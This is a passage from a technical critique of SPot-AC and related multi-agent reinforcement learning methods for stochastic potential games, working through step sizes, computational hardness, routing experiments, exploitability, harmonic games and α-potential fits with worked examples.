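### Why the steps must be small

A step that is best for one agent acting alone can sharply lower the potential when all agents take it at once. In one example, eight firms play a Cournot game in which the price is 3 minus total output and production is free. In equilibrium each firm produces 1/3, and the potential reaches its maximum of 4. If all the firms start at zero and follow their own gradients with a step size of 0.5, each raises its output to 1.5. A firm that did this alone would be making its best response and would earn 2.25. But when all eight do it, total output is 12, the price falls to −9, and the potential drops from 0 to −45. In the next round they all cut their output back to zero, and the cycle repeats.

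Each update multiplies the error in total output by $1-9\eta$, as long as no firm's output reaches zero, so the eight firms converge only if the step size $\eta$ is below 2/9. A single firm adjusting on its own could use any step size below 1. This is why the step sizes in the convergence theorems depend on the number of agents. For team games, Ding and colleagues use $(1-\gamma)/(2NA)$, which is 0.000125 for eight agents with five actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Their $1/\epsilon^2$ result for general Markov potential games requires a step of about $3\times10^{-11}$ in the same example, even with $\kappa=1$. Cen and colleagues allow much larger steps, up to about 0.05 for 100 agents if the potential has a large range, and up to 0.25 for a team game of any size.

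### Stopping at the wrong peak

Multiplying the earlier coordination game's payoffs by five gives a team game that pays 10 if both agents choose A, 5 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Agents that follow gradients can again get stuck at BB. If their initial probabilities of choosing A are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and they follow exact gradients with very small steps, they end up at BB whenever the two initial probabilities sum to less than 2/3, which happens in 2/9 of cases.

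SPot-AC can stop in the same place. Even if its critic correctly assigns 10 to AA, each actor can change only its own action, and switching to A alone would give 0. A little exploration doesn't help, because if the other agent tries A 5% of the time, choosing A earns 0.5 on average and choosing B earns 4.75.

In this game, agents who start by choosing A and B equally often will reach A. With more agents, the same start may not lead to A. Suppose eight agents all receive 10 if everyone chooses A, and otherwise 5 times the fraction who choose B. If the other seven choose A and B equally often, A gives an agent an average reward of about 2.27 and B about 2.81. All eight therefore move towards B and end up with 5. If they all start with the same probability of choosing A, it must be above about 67% for them to reach 10.

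SPotQ would avoid this trap because it maximises over joint actions. The eight-agent example has only 256 joint actions to compare, but the number doubles with each additional agent.

### Can SPot-AC find an equilibrium in polynomial time?

Mguni and colleagues extend Mguni's 2020 polynomial-time claim to SPot-AC. Computers can solve a Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. But in the team problem each action is a joint action, and 20 agents with five actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions. With continuous actions, as in the paper's routing games, the number of joint actions is infinite.

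Ordinary Markov decision processes are tractable because they belong to the complexity class P, provided that the input lists every state and action. According to a footnote in the paper, they belong to PSPACE, "which can be solved tractably". But PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in NP.

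No method is likely to find the best joint action quickly in general, even in a simple team game. Suppose each radio in a network uses one of two channels, and every radio receives a reward equal to the number of links whose two ends use different channels. This shared reward is itself a potential function, and there is only one state, so the equivalence theorem holds. But finding the best joint action means solving the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the number of radios unless P equals NP.

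The radios can easily find an equilibrium of this game by switching channels one at a time, and only when a switch raises the reward. Each switch adds at least 1 to the reward, so they need at most as many switches as there are links. But when the links have different weights, this process can take exponentially many switches. Finding an equilibrium in which no radio randomises is then PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum where improvements can be checked efficiently. No known algorithm solves PLS-complete problems in polynomial time.

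These hardness results are compatible with the convergence rates because a bound of $1/\epsilon^2$ is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ but exponential in the number of digits of accuracy. If an exact equilibrium requires 30 binary digits, the bound is about $10^{18}$ iterations. Ding and colleagues get polynomial dependence on the number of agents by looking for an approximate equilibrium and accepting whichever one the agents reach. The equivalence theorem of Mguni and colleagues instead requires the best joint policy. A single SPot-AC update takes little computation even with many agents, but the paper doesn't bound the number of updates needed to find that policy or guarantee that the agents will find it.

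## What did convergence look like in the routing and navigation experiments?

No theorem bounds the number of updates SPot-AC needs, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. The fitting error levelled off quickly, and in a small routing network SPot-AC ended closer to equilibrium than five other algorithms. But independent Q-learning, which fits no potential, did almost as well. Most of the other results show how much reward the agents earned rather than whether they reached an equilibrium.

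### The routing game

In the main experiments of Mguni and colleagues, four, six or eight agents send goods through a network. Each agent starts with its own commodity at a source node and at each step divides it among the outgoing edges until it reaches a target node. The penalty for using an edge grows with the amount it carries, so the agents have a reason to avoid one another's routes.

Whether this is a potential game depends on how the costs rise. Suppose an agent with flow $x_i$ on an edge pays $x_i\,c(X)$, where $X$ is the total flow on that edge. For two agents, the cross-derivatives of their costs are

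$$c'(X)+x_1c''(X)\quad\text{and}\quad c'(X)+x_2c''(X).$$

The cross-derivatives are equal for all flows only if $c''=0$, so that the cost per unit rises linearly. The game then has the same structure as the Cournot game. If the cost per unit is $X^2$ instead, and the two flows are 0.6 and 0.2, the cross-derivatives are 2.8 and 2.0, so there is no exact potential. Mguni and colleagues call their routing games "non-atomic", a term that normally describes games with infinitely many agents, each too small to affect congestion. Those games have a potential whatever the shape of the cost function, but that result does not apply to four agents who each control a sizeable flow.

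State transitivity is a problem even with linear costs. Suppose two agents each have one unit at a node and send it down the same edge, where the cost per unit equals the total flow. Each agent's cost is 2. If agent 1 still has a second unit at the node and sends that too, its cost is 6 and agent 2's is 3, so the same change of state raises one agent's cost by 4 and the other's by 1. With costs of this kind, good results in the routing games would show that SPot-AC can work outside the conditions of its theorem.

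### What the fitting curve measures

In the routing games, the squared error of difference regression levelled off after about 200 iterations with a batch size of 2, whether there were four, six or eight agents. Mguni and colleagues conclude that the method can easily handle large numbers of agents.

Training used surprisingly little data. If each iteration uses one batch of two samples, 200 iterations use 400 samples. With eight agents and 20 nodes, the state alone has 160 numbers, and a general quadratic function of 160 variables has 12,880 coefficients for its squares and products. Even if every sample provides one payoff change per agent, there are only 3,200 equations. So the network can't have learned an arbitrary potential this quickly. Either the congestion costs have a simple structure that the network learned, or the samples were similar enough that a rough approximation fitted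 them all.

A flat loss curve means that training has stopped reducing the average error on the sampled data. This can happen when the learned potential is accurate, but also when the learning rate is too low, when the network can't represent the true potential, or when no potential exists. The height of the curve is more informative than its slope, but it has to be compared with a reference, such as the loss of a constant function, which predicts no change for any deviation. Noise in the rewards also limits how low the expected loss can go. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even the true potential has an expected squared error of 0.02 on payoff changes.

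The average can also hide large errors. Suppose one fitted potential is off by 0.01 on every deviation, while another is exact except on one deviation in 10,000, where it is off by 1. Both have a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but an agent might gain almost nothing by deviating under the first and a great deal under the second. A random sample of 400 deviations would include the bad one only about 4% of the time, so the error would probably never appear in the training curve. The robustness bound of Mguni and colleagues depends on the largest error, which this curve does not measure.

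### Exploitability in the Braess network

The most direct evidence about equilibrium comes from a small network named after Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make everyone's journey longer. Return is an unreliable measure of convergence to equilibrium in such a network, because agents who all avoided the extra road could do better than agents at an equilibrium. Exploitability is a better measure because it is based on how much agents could still gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs.

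Agents learn separately in two of the compared methods, independent Q-learning and DDPG. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates the value of its own actions. DDPG is a single-agent actor-critic method for continuous actions, and MADDPG extends it with critics that take all agents' actions as input. COVDN and COMIX were designed for teams and combine the agents' individual values into a team value.

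| Algorithm | Exploitability | Multiple of SPot-AC's |
|---|---|---|
| SPot-AC | 0.0084 | 1 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.0122 | 1.5 |
| DDPG | 0.0234 | 2.8 |
| MADDPG | 0.0274 | 3.3 |
| COVDN | 0.0373 | 4.4 |
| COMIX | 0.139 | 16.5 |

SPot-AC does best, with a large lead over the team methods, as one would expect if the fitted potential represents individual incentives better than a team value does. Independent Q-learning, the simplest method in the table, comes second. It beats every baseline with a more elaborate critic, although Mguni and colleagues write that independent learners are ill-suited to multi-agent systems and often fail to learn. This result isn't very surprising, because agents in a potential game can already increase the potential by following their own rewards.

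The difference between SPot-AC and independent Q-learning is 0.0038, which is too small to interpret without knowing how much the results vary between training runs. The difference may also depend on how well the best responses were approximated. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical procedure, though for different games, in which a single "exploiter" agent is trained by deep Q-learning against a fixed learned policy. An exploiter that misses the best response underestimates the available gain, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling noise. If the approximate responses found 60% of the available gain against SPot-AC and 90% against independent Q-learning, the true figures would be about 0.0140 and 0.0136, reversing the order.

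The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the potential. MADDPG is the closest control, but it lacks both SPot-AC's fitted potential reward and its shared critic. A better control would keep the shared critic and train it on the agents' average reward. If that version did equally well, the shared critic would explain SPot-AC's advantage.

### Returns in the larger networks

For the larger routing games, Mguni and colleagues plot average return over five runs and report that SPot-AC outperformed baselines including MADDPG and COMIX. Five runs are enough to detect a large difference. If two algorithms were equivalent, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five runs of a given one would beat all five runs of the other. Five runs are much less useful for judging small differences or rare failures.

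A more basic limitation is that the networks were selected to have efficient equilibria. Mguni and colleagues explain that equilibrium play in such networks gives the agents a higher total return, so return can serve as a measure of performance. But a high return doesn't show that the agents reached an equilibrium by learning their individual incentives. For example, if two identical roads get slower as traffic increases, an even split is both an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. An algorithm that simply maximised the agents' total reward would look just as successful.

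This selection also leaves out the games in which a fitted potential is most likely to mislead, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where increasing the potential lowers everyone's reward. A good average return in a network where individual and collective interests agree is not evidence about those games.

The size of the larger networks is also unclear. The text gives 20 and 40 nodes, but the figure captions give 59 and 200. With eight agents, a state that records each agent's commodity at every node has 320 numbers for 40 nodes and 1,600 for 200. The claim that the method scales to large networks depends partly on which node counts are correct.

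### Navigation

For the navigation experiments, Mguni and colleagues plot distance to the target and collisions between agents, and report that SPot-AC outperformed the baselines. They describe the task as previously unsolvable.

Distance and collisions are sensible measures of how well the agents navigate, but they don't establish whether the agents have reached an equilibrium. An agent can be close to its target and collision-free and still have a better route available. Two selfish agents may also get in each other's way at an equilibrium, even though each is responding as well as it can to the other.

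One of the two measures can also improve while the other worsens. The potential counts each pair's collision cost once, whereas the sum of the agents' rewards counts it twice. Suppose a shortcut reduces one agent's distance cost by 1.5 but adds 1 to the collision cost of each agent in a pair. The potential rises by 0.5 and the total reward falls by 0.5, so agents would take the shortcut if trained on the potential but not if trained on total reward. A shorter distance to the target is therefore clearly an improvement only if collisions don't increase.

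### Enlarging the dummy term

Mguni and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that vary one ingredient to see how much it matters. The first used routing games with four and six agents and rewards of the form

$$R_i=J(s,a)+c\,L_i(s,a_{-i}),$$

where $J$ is the shared part and $L_i$ is a dummy term. They increased $c$ from 0, which gives a team game, to 5. SPot-AC had a better average return than the DDPG-based algorithms, whose performance fell most. COMIX and COVDN performed at a similar level, which probably means similar to SPot-AC.

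Since $J$ is a potential of each stage game for every value of $c$, a method that fits payoff differences perfectly would train its agents on the same objective at every $c$. The measured return still includes $c\,L_i$, so it can change with $c$ even when the policies don't. For example, if $L_i$ adds up to −2 over an episode, raising $c$ from 0 to 5 lowers the return by 10. Comparing algorithms at the same $c$ is reasonable, but a lower return at a higher $c$ doesn't by itself mean that an algorithm has learned less.

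Mguni and colleagues attribute the decline of the DDPG-based methods to their "team-game requirement". This doesn't fit ordinary DDPG or MADDPG, both of which can train each agent on its own reward. It would fit COMIX and COVDN better, but their performance held up well. Noise is a more likely explanation, at least for DDPG. An independent DDPG critic doesn't take the other agents' actions as input, so part of the dummy term acts as random variation in its reward. The variance of that part grows with $c^2$, so it is 25 times larger at $c=5$ than at $c=1$. SPot-AC removes this variation when it fits the potential, a real advantage that the ablation may well reflect.

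However, the same sweep should worsen the flaw in the equivalence theorem, because the incentive to steer the game towards states with higher dummy terms grows in proportion to $c$. If $L_i$ varies by at most 1, the upper bound on what an agent could gain by deviating from the team optimum rises from 99 at $c=1$ to 495 at $c=5$. The actual gain in these networks may be far smaller, or zero. Checking this would require measuring exploitability at each value of $c$ rather than average return, because a team plan can earn a high return even when one agent would do better by abandoning it.

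### Adding a reward that has no potential

The second ablation used a four-agent routing game and added $c$ times a "non-potential" reward to each agent's original reward, with $c$ between 0 and 0.5. SPot-AC handled small values of $c$, but its performance declined at larger ones. The performance of the DDPG baselines declined faster.

Mguni and colleagues write the added reward as a function $J$ without an index for the agent. If $J$ were the same function of the joint action for every agent, the new game would still be a potential game, with the original potential plus $cJ$ as its potential. The added rewards must therefore have differed between agents for the test to work as intended, but the formula doesn't show how they differed or how large they were. If the added reward were typically ten times as large as the original, $c=0.1$ would already give the two equal weight. Without this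 information, the finding that SPot-AC tolerates "small deviations" is hard to apply to another game.

The fitting loss could provide a more useful scale. If the original game has an exact potential and the candidate function can fit any potential, the smallest achievable loss in difference regression is proportional to $c^2$, so it is 25 times as large at $c=0.5$ as at $c=0.1$. If performance began to fall at a similar loss in several games, practitioners could use that loss as a warning threshold, but one sweep in one game can't establish it.

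### Replications and related tests

SPot-AC appears to have no published replication or released code, and no later paper appears to use it as a baseline. The conference page for Mguni and colleagues' paper has an abstract and a video but no link to code. Most later work on fitted potentials has developed separately from SPot-AC. Kalanther and colleagues released code for NePPO and highlight comparisons with IPPO and MAPPO, two widely used policy-gradient baselines. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) leaves stochastic games to future work.

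Reproducing the experiments from the paper alone would require some guesswork. The paper gives conflicting network sizes, and its appendix lists a numerical Cournot game with $\beta=-1$ despite defining $\beta$ as positive. With the other constants listed, each firm's reward in the two-firm case becomes $a_i(a_1+a_2)$, so the price rises with output and the game becomes one of coordination instead of competition. If outputs can range from −1 to 1, the equilibria are the two corners where both firms choose 1 or both choose −1. The negative $\beta$ is probably a sign error.

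The closest related test is Ghaemi's (2022) master's thesis, *Decentralized Value-Based Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Potential Games*, which uses the same definition of a stochastic potential game. Each agent learned from its own reward, with no fitted potential and no information about the other agents' actions. The agents updated their action values quickly and their estimates of each state's long-run value slowly, and chose actions less randomly as training went on.

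Ghaemi's routing game was much simpler than the ones used for SPot-AC. Agents moved from a source through two layers of two nodes each, and they couldn't split their loads. In all eight runs with four agents and all eight runs with eight agents, the agents learned to spread out in a way that minimised congestion. The plots cover about 10,000 iterations for four agents and 100,000 for eight. Ghaemi's formula gives 17 states for the smaller game and 257 for the larger, so some slowdown is expected.

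The method also succeeded in all eight runs of a game in which crowding changes the state. Eight agents choose among four facilities, and if more than four pick the same one, all eight move to a state with a large penalty. They can leave that state only by putting exactly two agents at each facility. The plotted runs settled within about 1,000 iterations.

These results support the idea that independent learners can solve some stochastic potential games without a fitted potential, but they don't show how SPot-AC would have done on the same tasks. Ghaemi used a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward two steps away counted a quarter as much as an immediate one, and planning mattered much less than it would at 0.99. The convergence curves track the distance between the current policy and the run's own final policy, so they fall to zero wherever a run ends. Ghaemi's separate finding that the final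 policies were optimal is stronger evidence. The thesis proves convergence to an equilibrium only under an extra assumption and leaves the general case as a conjecture.

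## Which games have no potential function, and what do learners do there?

An exact potential requires any two players to shift each other's incentives equally. Congestion games often meet this condition, because a driver who joins a road makes it less attractive to everyone else by a similar amount. Pursuit games don't meet it, because the pursuer wants to approach the evader and the evader wants to get away. In games without a potential, learners may circle forever or spiral away from the equilibrium, though in some of these games they converge.

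### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. When both show heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching to tails as well, player 2 gains 2 by going back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same. Both players now show heads again, but the payoff changes sum to 8 instead of zero, so the game fails the closed-cycle test.

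Difference regression returns a flat function for this game. In any two-by-two game, if all four deviations have equal weight, the best fit misses each deviation's payoff change by a quarter of the loop's sum. Here the sum is 8, so the error is 2, which is the whole payoff change, and the fitted differences are all zero. Agents that receive this function as a common reward learn nothing about the game and might both show heads forever, although player 2 could gain 2 by switching. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix heads and tails evenly.

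A flat fit is at least easy to recognise. Rock-paper-scissors also has a flat fit when every win pays 1, but not when rock wins 2 from scissors. The formulas in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* then give a best-fitting potential that adds 1/3 for each player who chooses rock, 0 for paper and −1/3 for scissors. It is highest when both players choose rock, where either could gain 1 by switching to paper. In equilibrium, each player chooses paper half the time and rock only a quarter of the time. The fit has a mean squared error of 3.56 on payoff changes, compared with 3.78 for a constant function, so the training loss would fall slightly and then level off, with the learned potential favouring the wrong action.

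### Unequal influence

Suppose two players choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ and have payoffs

$$u_1=-\tfrac12x_1^2+a\,x_1x_2,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac12x_2^2+b\,x_1x_2.$$

Player 1's best response is $ax_2$ and player 2's is $bx_1$, so $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each player responds to the other. They are also the two cross-derivatives, so the game has an exact potential only if $a=b$. With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.4$, it has no exact potential.

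Doubling player 2's payoff makes both cross-derivatives 0.8, which gives this game an exact potential without changing any player's preferences. The original game is therefore a weighted potential game, meaning that a single function matches every player's payoff changes once each player's payoff is multiplied by its own positive constant. So a seemingly harmless rescaling of one agent's rewards can create or destroy an exact potential.

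With three players, rescaling usually isn't enough. If $V_{ij}$ is the effect of player $j$'s choice on player $i$'s incentive, the scales $w_i$ must satisfy $w_iV_{ij}=w_jV_{ji}$ for every pair. When all the effects are nonzero, this is possible only if

$$V_{12}V_{23}V_{31}=V_{21}V_{32}V_{13}.$$

Chen and Maheshwari draw such weights at random in network games with 3 and 50 players, so the equality holds with probability zero. Without rescaling, an exact potential in the 50-player game would require 1,225 pairs of weights to match. When each player controls several numbers, the weights become matrices $M_{ij}$, as in the general quadratic game of *Linear Lower Bounds and Conditioning of Differentiable Games* (2019). An exact potential then requires each $M_{ij}$ to equal the transpose of $M_{ji}$.

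Rescaling the payoffs by positive factors can't produce a potential function if the players' cross-derivatives have opposite signs, as they do in a pursuit. Suppose the pursuer's payoff is $-(x_1-x_2)^2$ and the evader's is $(x_1-x_2)^2$. The cross-derivatives are 2 and −2. If both players follow their gradients along an unbounded line, they move in the same direction at the same speed, so the gap between them never changes.

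Now suppose that each player chooses one position between −1 and 1. In equilibrium, the pursuer stays in the middle and the evader chooses either end with equal probability. If the training samples cover the interval evenly, difference regression returns $x_2^2-x_1^2$. Maximizing this function puts the pursuer in the middle, but it gives the evader the same reward at either end, even if the evader always chooses the same one. In that case, the pursuer could gain 1 by moving to that end.

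The fitted function is the exact potential of a different game, in which the pursuer's payoff is $-(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ and the evader's is $x_1^2+x_2^2$. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to show that a zero-sum game can have a potential. The players' interests are completely opposed, but neither player's choice affects what the other should do.

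Pursuit appears in several settings that machine-learning researchers study. Kalanther and colleagues test their method in a simulated world where some agents gather food while others try to tag them. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. All-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins, have a similar cycle. Bidders outbid each other until winning is barely worthwhile, the loser drops its bid to zero, the winner lowers its bid, and the bidding starts again.

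### How special are potential games?

With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, a game has $nm^n$ payoffs. A potential game combines $m^n$ values of the potential with $m^{n-1}$ values of each player's dummy term. One of these numbers is redundant, because adding a constant to the potential and subtracting it from every dummy term leaves the payoffs unchanged. Potential games therefore fill

$$m^n+nm^{n-1}-1$$

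of the $nm^n$ dimensions, as *Flows and Decompositions of Games* derives. The remaining dimensions are the number of independent equations that the payoffs must satisfy for a potential to exist.

| Players | Actions each | All games | Potential games | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 119 | 81 |
| 8 | 5 | 3,125,000 | 1,015,624 | 2,109,376 |

Two-by-two games with an exact potential fill only seven of the eight dimensions of the space of two-by-two games, so they take up none of its volume, just as a flat sheet takes up none of a room's. If the payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, even a two-by-two game has an exact potential with probability zero. Games that do have one usually have it because of a rule, such as a congestion cost that is the same for everyone on the road.

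### Splitting a game into three parts

Every finite game is the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a non-strategic part, and *Flows and Decompositions of Games* proves that this split is unique. The non-strategic part is each player's average payoff over its own actions, given what the others do.

In a harmonic game, the payoff changes from all the unilateral deviations available at any joint strategy sum to zero. Matching pennies is an example, since at every joint strategy one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. This definition nearly rules out equilibria in which nobody randomises. At such an equilibrium no deviation brings a gain, so the changes sum to zero only if each is zero, which makes every player indifferent between all its actions. It is always an equilibrium for every player to choose uniformly at random among its actions, but not always the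 only one. In a two-player harmonic game where one player has two actions and the other has three, there are infinitely many equilibria.

For two players with $m$ actions each, the split has a simple formula. Let $A$ and $B$ be the payoff tables of players 1 and 2 after subtracting the non-strategic part. Player 1's potential and harmonic parts are

$$A_P=\tfrac12(A+B)+\Gamma,\qquad A_H=\tfrac12(A-B)-\Gamma,$$

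and player 2's are $B_P=\tfrac12(A+B)-\Gamma$ and $B_H=-A_H$. The entry of $\Gamma$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is half the difference between the average of row $i$ of $A$ and the average of column $j$ of $B$. The harmonic part is therefore zero-sum, while the potential part comes mainly from the interests that the players share.

Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar split for smooth games. They write the matrix of derivatives of the players' gradients as the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one, whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. The antisymmetric part is zero everywhere in a potential game, and the symmetric part is zero everywhere in what they call a Hamiltonian game. In the quadratic game with influences 0.8 and 0.4, the symmetric part has 0.6 in both off-diagonal positions, and the antisymmetric part has 0.2 and −0.2. The split is made separately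 at each point, and the symmetric parts need not be the second derivatives of any single function, so the split doesn't automatically provide a common reward.

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* uses the split of finite games to define potentialness, a score between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the square root of the sum of squared payoff changes in the potential part, and let $h$ be the same quantity for the harmonic part. Potentialness is $p/(p+h)$. It is 0 for matching pennies, 0.2 for the lopsided rock-paper-scissors above, and 1 for any exact potential game. The paper gives the Battle of the Sexes a score of 0.94, but the score depends on the payoffs. In the version in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, the players get 3 and 2 if they coordinate on one option, 2 and 3 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing otherwise. The payoff changes around the loop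 in that version sum to zero, so its score is 1.

### Circles and spirals

In a smooth version of matching pennies, player 1 chooses a number $x$ and player 2 chooses a number $y$. Player 1 receives $xy$ and player 2 receives $-xy$, so player 1 wants the numbers to have the same sign and player 2 wants them to have opposite signs. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$.

Player 1's gradient is $y$ and player 2's is $-x$, so the players always move at right angles to the line that joins them to the equilibrium. With infinitesimal steps they travel in a circle, and $x^2+y^2$ stays constant. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* compares this to the conservation of energy in a physical system. Actual learners take steps of some size $\eta$, and after one simultaneous step,

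$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, this is about 0.5% per step, or 37% per lap of 63 steps. With $\eta=0.01$, a lap takes 628 steps and adds about 3%. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. If the step size shrinks as $1/t$, where $t$ counts the steps, the distance never quite doubles, but the players never get closer to the equilibrium than they started.

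Taking turns, which guarantees convergence in a finite potential game, doesn't bring these players to the equilibrium either. If player 2 responds to player 1's updated choice and $\eta$ is below 2, they stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium. The average of their choices over many laps is close to (0,0), but this helps only if the agents eventually use a mixture of their past policies, and most training methods keep only the latest one.

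Finite harmonic games behave much the same way. Replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of multiplicative updates, does not converge in any of them, and play keeps returning close to where it began, according to *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*.

The players in the smooth game have no potential, but they could all descend another function. Balduzzi and colleagues use half the squared length of the joint gradient, which in this game is $(x^2+y^2)/2$. Descending this function alone is risky in general games, because gradients also vanish where a player's payoff is lowest. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, therefore keeps each player's own gradient and adds a correction based on the antisymmetric part. With $\eta=0.1$ and a correction of equal weight, the players in this game get about 9% closer to the equilibrium at every step.

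When a generative adversarial network was trained to reproduce 16 clusters of points, ordinary simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the adjusted version converged quickly. But player 1's correction depends on how its choice affects player 2's gradient, so the players are no longer independent learners.

### Converging without a potential

Kalanther and colleagues tested learners on a family of two-by-two games with a parameter, here called $k$, that runs from 0 to 1. At $k=1$ the game is matching pennies. The table lists the payoff changes around the loop of four deviations, starting with player 2, and the resulting potentialness. The last column gives the maximum regret of IPPO, in which each agent trains on its own reward.

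| $k$ | Payoff changes | Sum | Potentialness | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5, −1, −0.25, +0.5 | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0, −0.4, +0.2, +0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.5, +0.2, +0.65, +1.1 | 2.45 | 0.35 | Did not converge |
| 0.6 | +1, +0.8, +1.1, +1.4 | 4.3 | 0.17 | Did not converge |
| 0.8 | +1.5, +1.4, +1.55, +1.7 | 6.15 | 0.07 | Did not converge |
| 1 | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 8 | 0 | 0.011 |

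None of these six games has an exact potential, but IPPO reached an equilibrium in the first two. In both, player 1 has an action that is better whatever player 2 does. Once player 1 has learned it, player 2 faces an ordinary single-agent problem. For $k$ above one third, all four changes are positive, so at every joint strategy one of the players gains by switching actions, and the learners can keep cycling around the loop. Such a loop is possible in a two-by-two game only if potentialness is below about 0.63.

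The low regret at $k=1$ is surprising, since matching pennies is the purest case of cycling. Regret may be low because policy networks usually start close to even mixing, which is the equilibrium of that game. At $k=0.4$, however, the equilibrium requires player 2 to choose its second action about 85% of the time.

Larger games show a similar pattern. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* reports experiments on random games with at least one strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse. Multiplicative updates that started with each player mixing evenly over their actions rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4, and mostly did when it was above 0.6. A run counted as converged only if every player's relative payoff loss fell to $10^{-8}$ within 2,000 iterations, so some runs counted as failures may have been converging slowly. Average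 potentialness fell as the games got larger, but equilibria without randomisation were still common. The share of games with at least one approached the known limit of about 63% for large random games.

The same paper examines auctions and contests with a discrete set of bids. Learning failed in all-pay auctions, but it converged in first-price and second-price auctions, and in contests where each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. None of these games has an exact potential. The paper also varies the relative weight of each game's potential and harmonic parts. In each game, learning began to converge when a strict equilibrium appeared. This happened at a different potentialness for each game, so no single value of potentialness separates the games where learning converges from those where it doesn't.

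In smooth games, learners can converge even when the two players' influences are exactly opposite. Take the payoffs

$$u_1=xy-\tfrac14x^2,\qquad u_2=y-xy-\tfrac14y^2.$$

The cross-derivatives are 1 and −1, so the game has no potential. Its equilibrium is (0.8, 0.4). The squared terms pull each player inwards. With a step size of 0.1, this pull outweighs the outward spiral, and each simultaneous gradient step brings the players about 4.5% closer to the equilibrium. They converge with any step size below 0.8.

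These agents would do worse with a fitted potential than with their own rewards. If the samples evenly cover choices between −3 and 3, difference regression returns $y-\tfrac14(x^2+y^2)$, because the two interaction terms cancel. Agents trained on this function would go to its peak at (0, 2), where player 1 could gain 3.75 by moving to $x=3$.

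## How close can a fitted function come when no exact potential exists?

When no function matches every incentive exactly, some functions still come closer than others. An α-potential function is a function $\Phi$ that gets every unilateral payoff change right to within $\alpha$. For every player $i$ and every deviation from $a_i$ to $a_i'$,

$$\Big|\big[\Phi(a_i',a_{-i})-\Phi(a_i,a_{-i})\big]-\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big|\le\alpha.$$

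If $\alpha$ is zero, $\Phi$ is an exact potential. Otherwise, any equilibrium of the team game with reward $\Phi$ is an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium of the original game. At a team equilibrium, no player can raise $\Phi$ by deviating alone. A deviation raises the player's own payoff by at most $\alpha$ more than it raises $\Phi$, so no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. If the agents get within $\varepsilon$ of the best team reward, the limit on that gain becomes $\alpha+\varepsilon$, as *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) notes.

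Matching pennies reaches the limit. A flat function has an $\alpha$ of 2 in this game, and if both players show heads, player 2 can gain exactly 2 by switching to tails.

Every game with bounded payoffs has an α-potential function for some $\alpha$, because a constant function works if $\alpha$ is as large as the biggest payoff change. So $\alpha$ means little until we compare it with the payoffs. In the last example of the previous section, where player 1 could gain 3.75 at the fitted function's peak, the fitted function has an $\alpha$ of 18. No function has a smaller $\alpha$, but a constant function already achieves 24, so the guarantee, though correct, rules out very little.

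The definition also applies to games with many steps if we replace actions with policies and payoffs with long-run values. The equivalence theorem fails in the game with states A and B, where player 1 could gain $9.5\gamma$ by abandoning the team's plan. The team value $W$ in that game has an $\alpha$ of at least $9.5\gamma$, although every stage game has an exact potential.

### Average error against worst-case error

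The guarantee depends on the largest error, but ordinary regression minimises the average squared error. The two criteria can favour different equilibria. Suppose player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 chooses one of ten actions. Player 1 gets 0 for B, and for A it gets 4 if player 2 chooses its first action and −2 otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 for its first action and 0 for any other. The only equilibrium is A with player 2's first action.

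This game has 100 deviations, not counting reversals. The table gives the least-squares fit to all of them and a function that minimizes the largest error.

| Joint strategy | Least squares | Smallest worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| A, first action | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| B, first action | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| A, any other action | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| B, any other action | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.63 |
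| Largest error | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Least squares has less than half the mean squared error, but it gets the sign of the most important deviation wrong. When player 2 chooses its first action, player 1 gains 4 by switching from B to A, while the fitted function falls by 0.5. Agents trained on this function would settle on B and the first action. The error arises because player 1 prefers B against the other nine of player 2's ten actions, and those cases dominate the fit. More data wouldn't help, since the regression already uses every deviation.

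The other function peaks at the true equilibrium. It also has team equilibria where player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses any other action, but player 2 can gain only 1 there, which is within the limit of 1.5.

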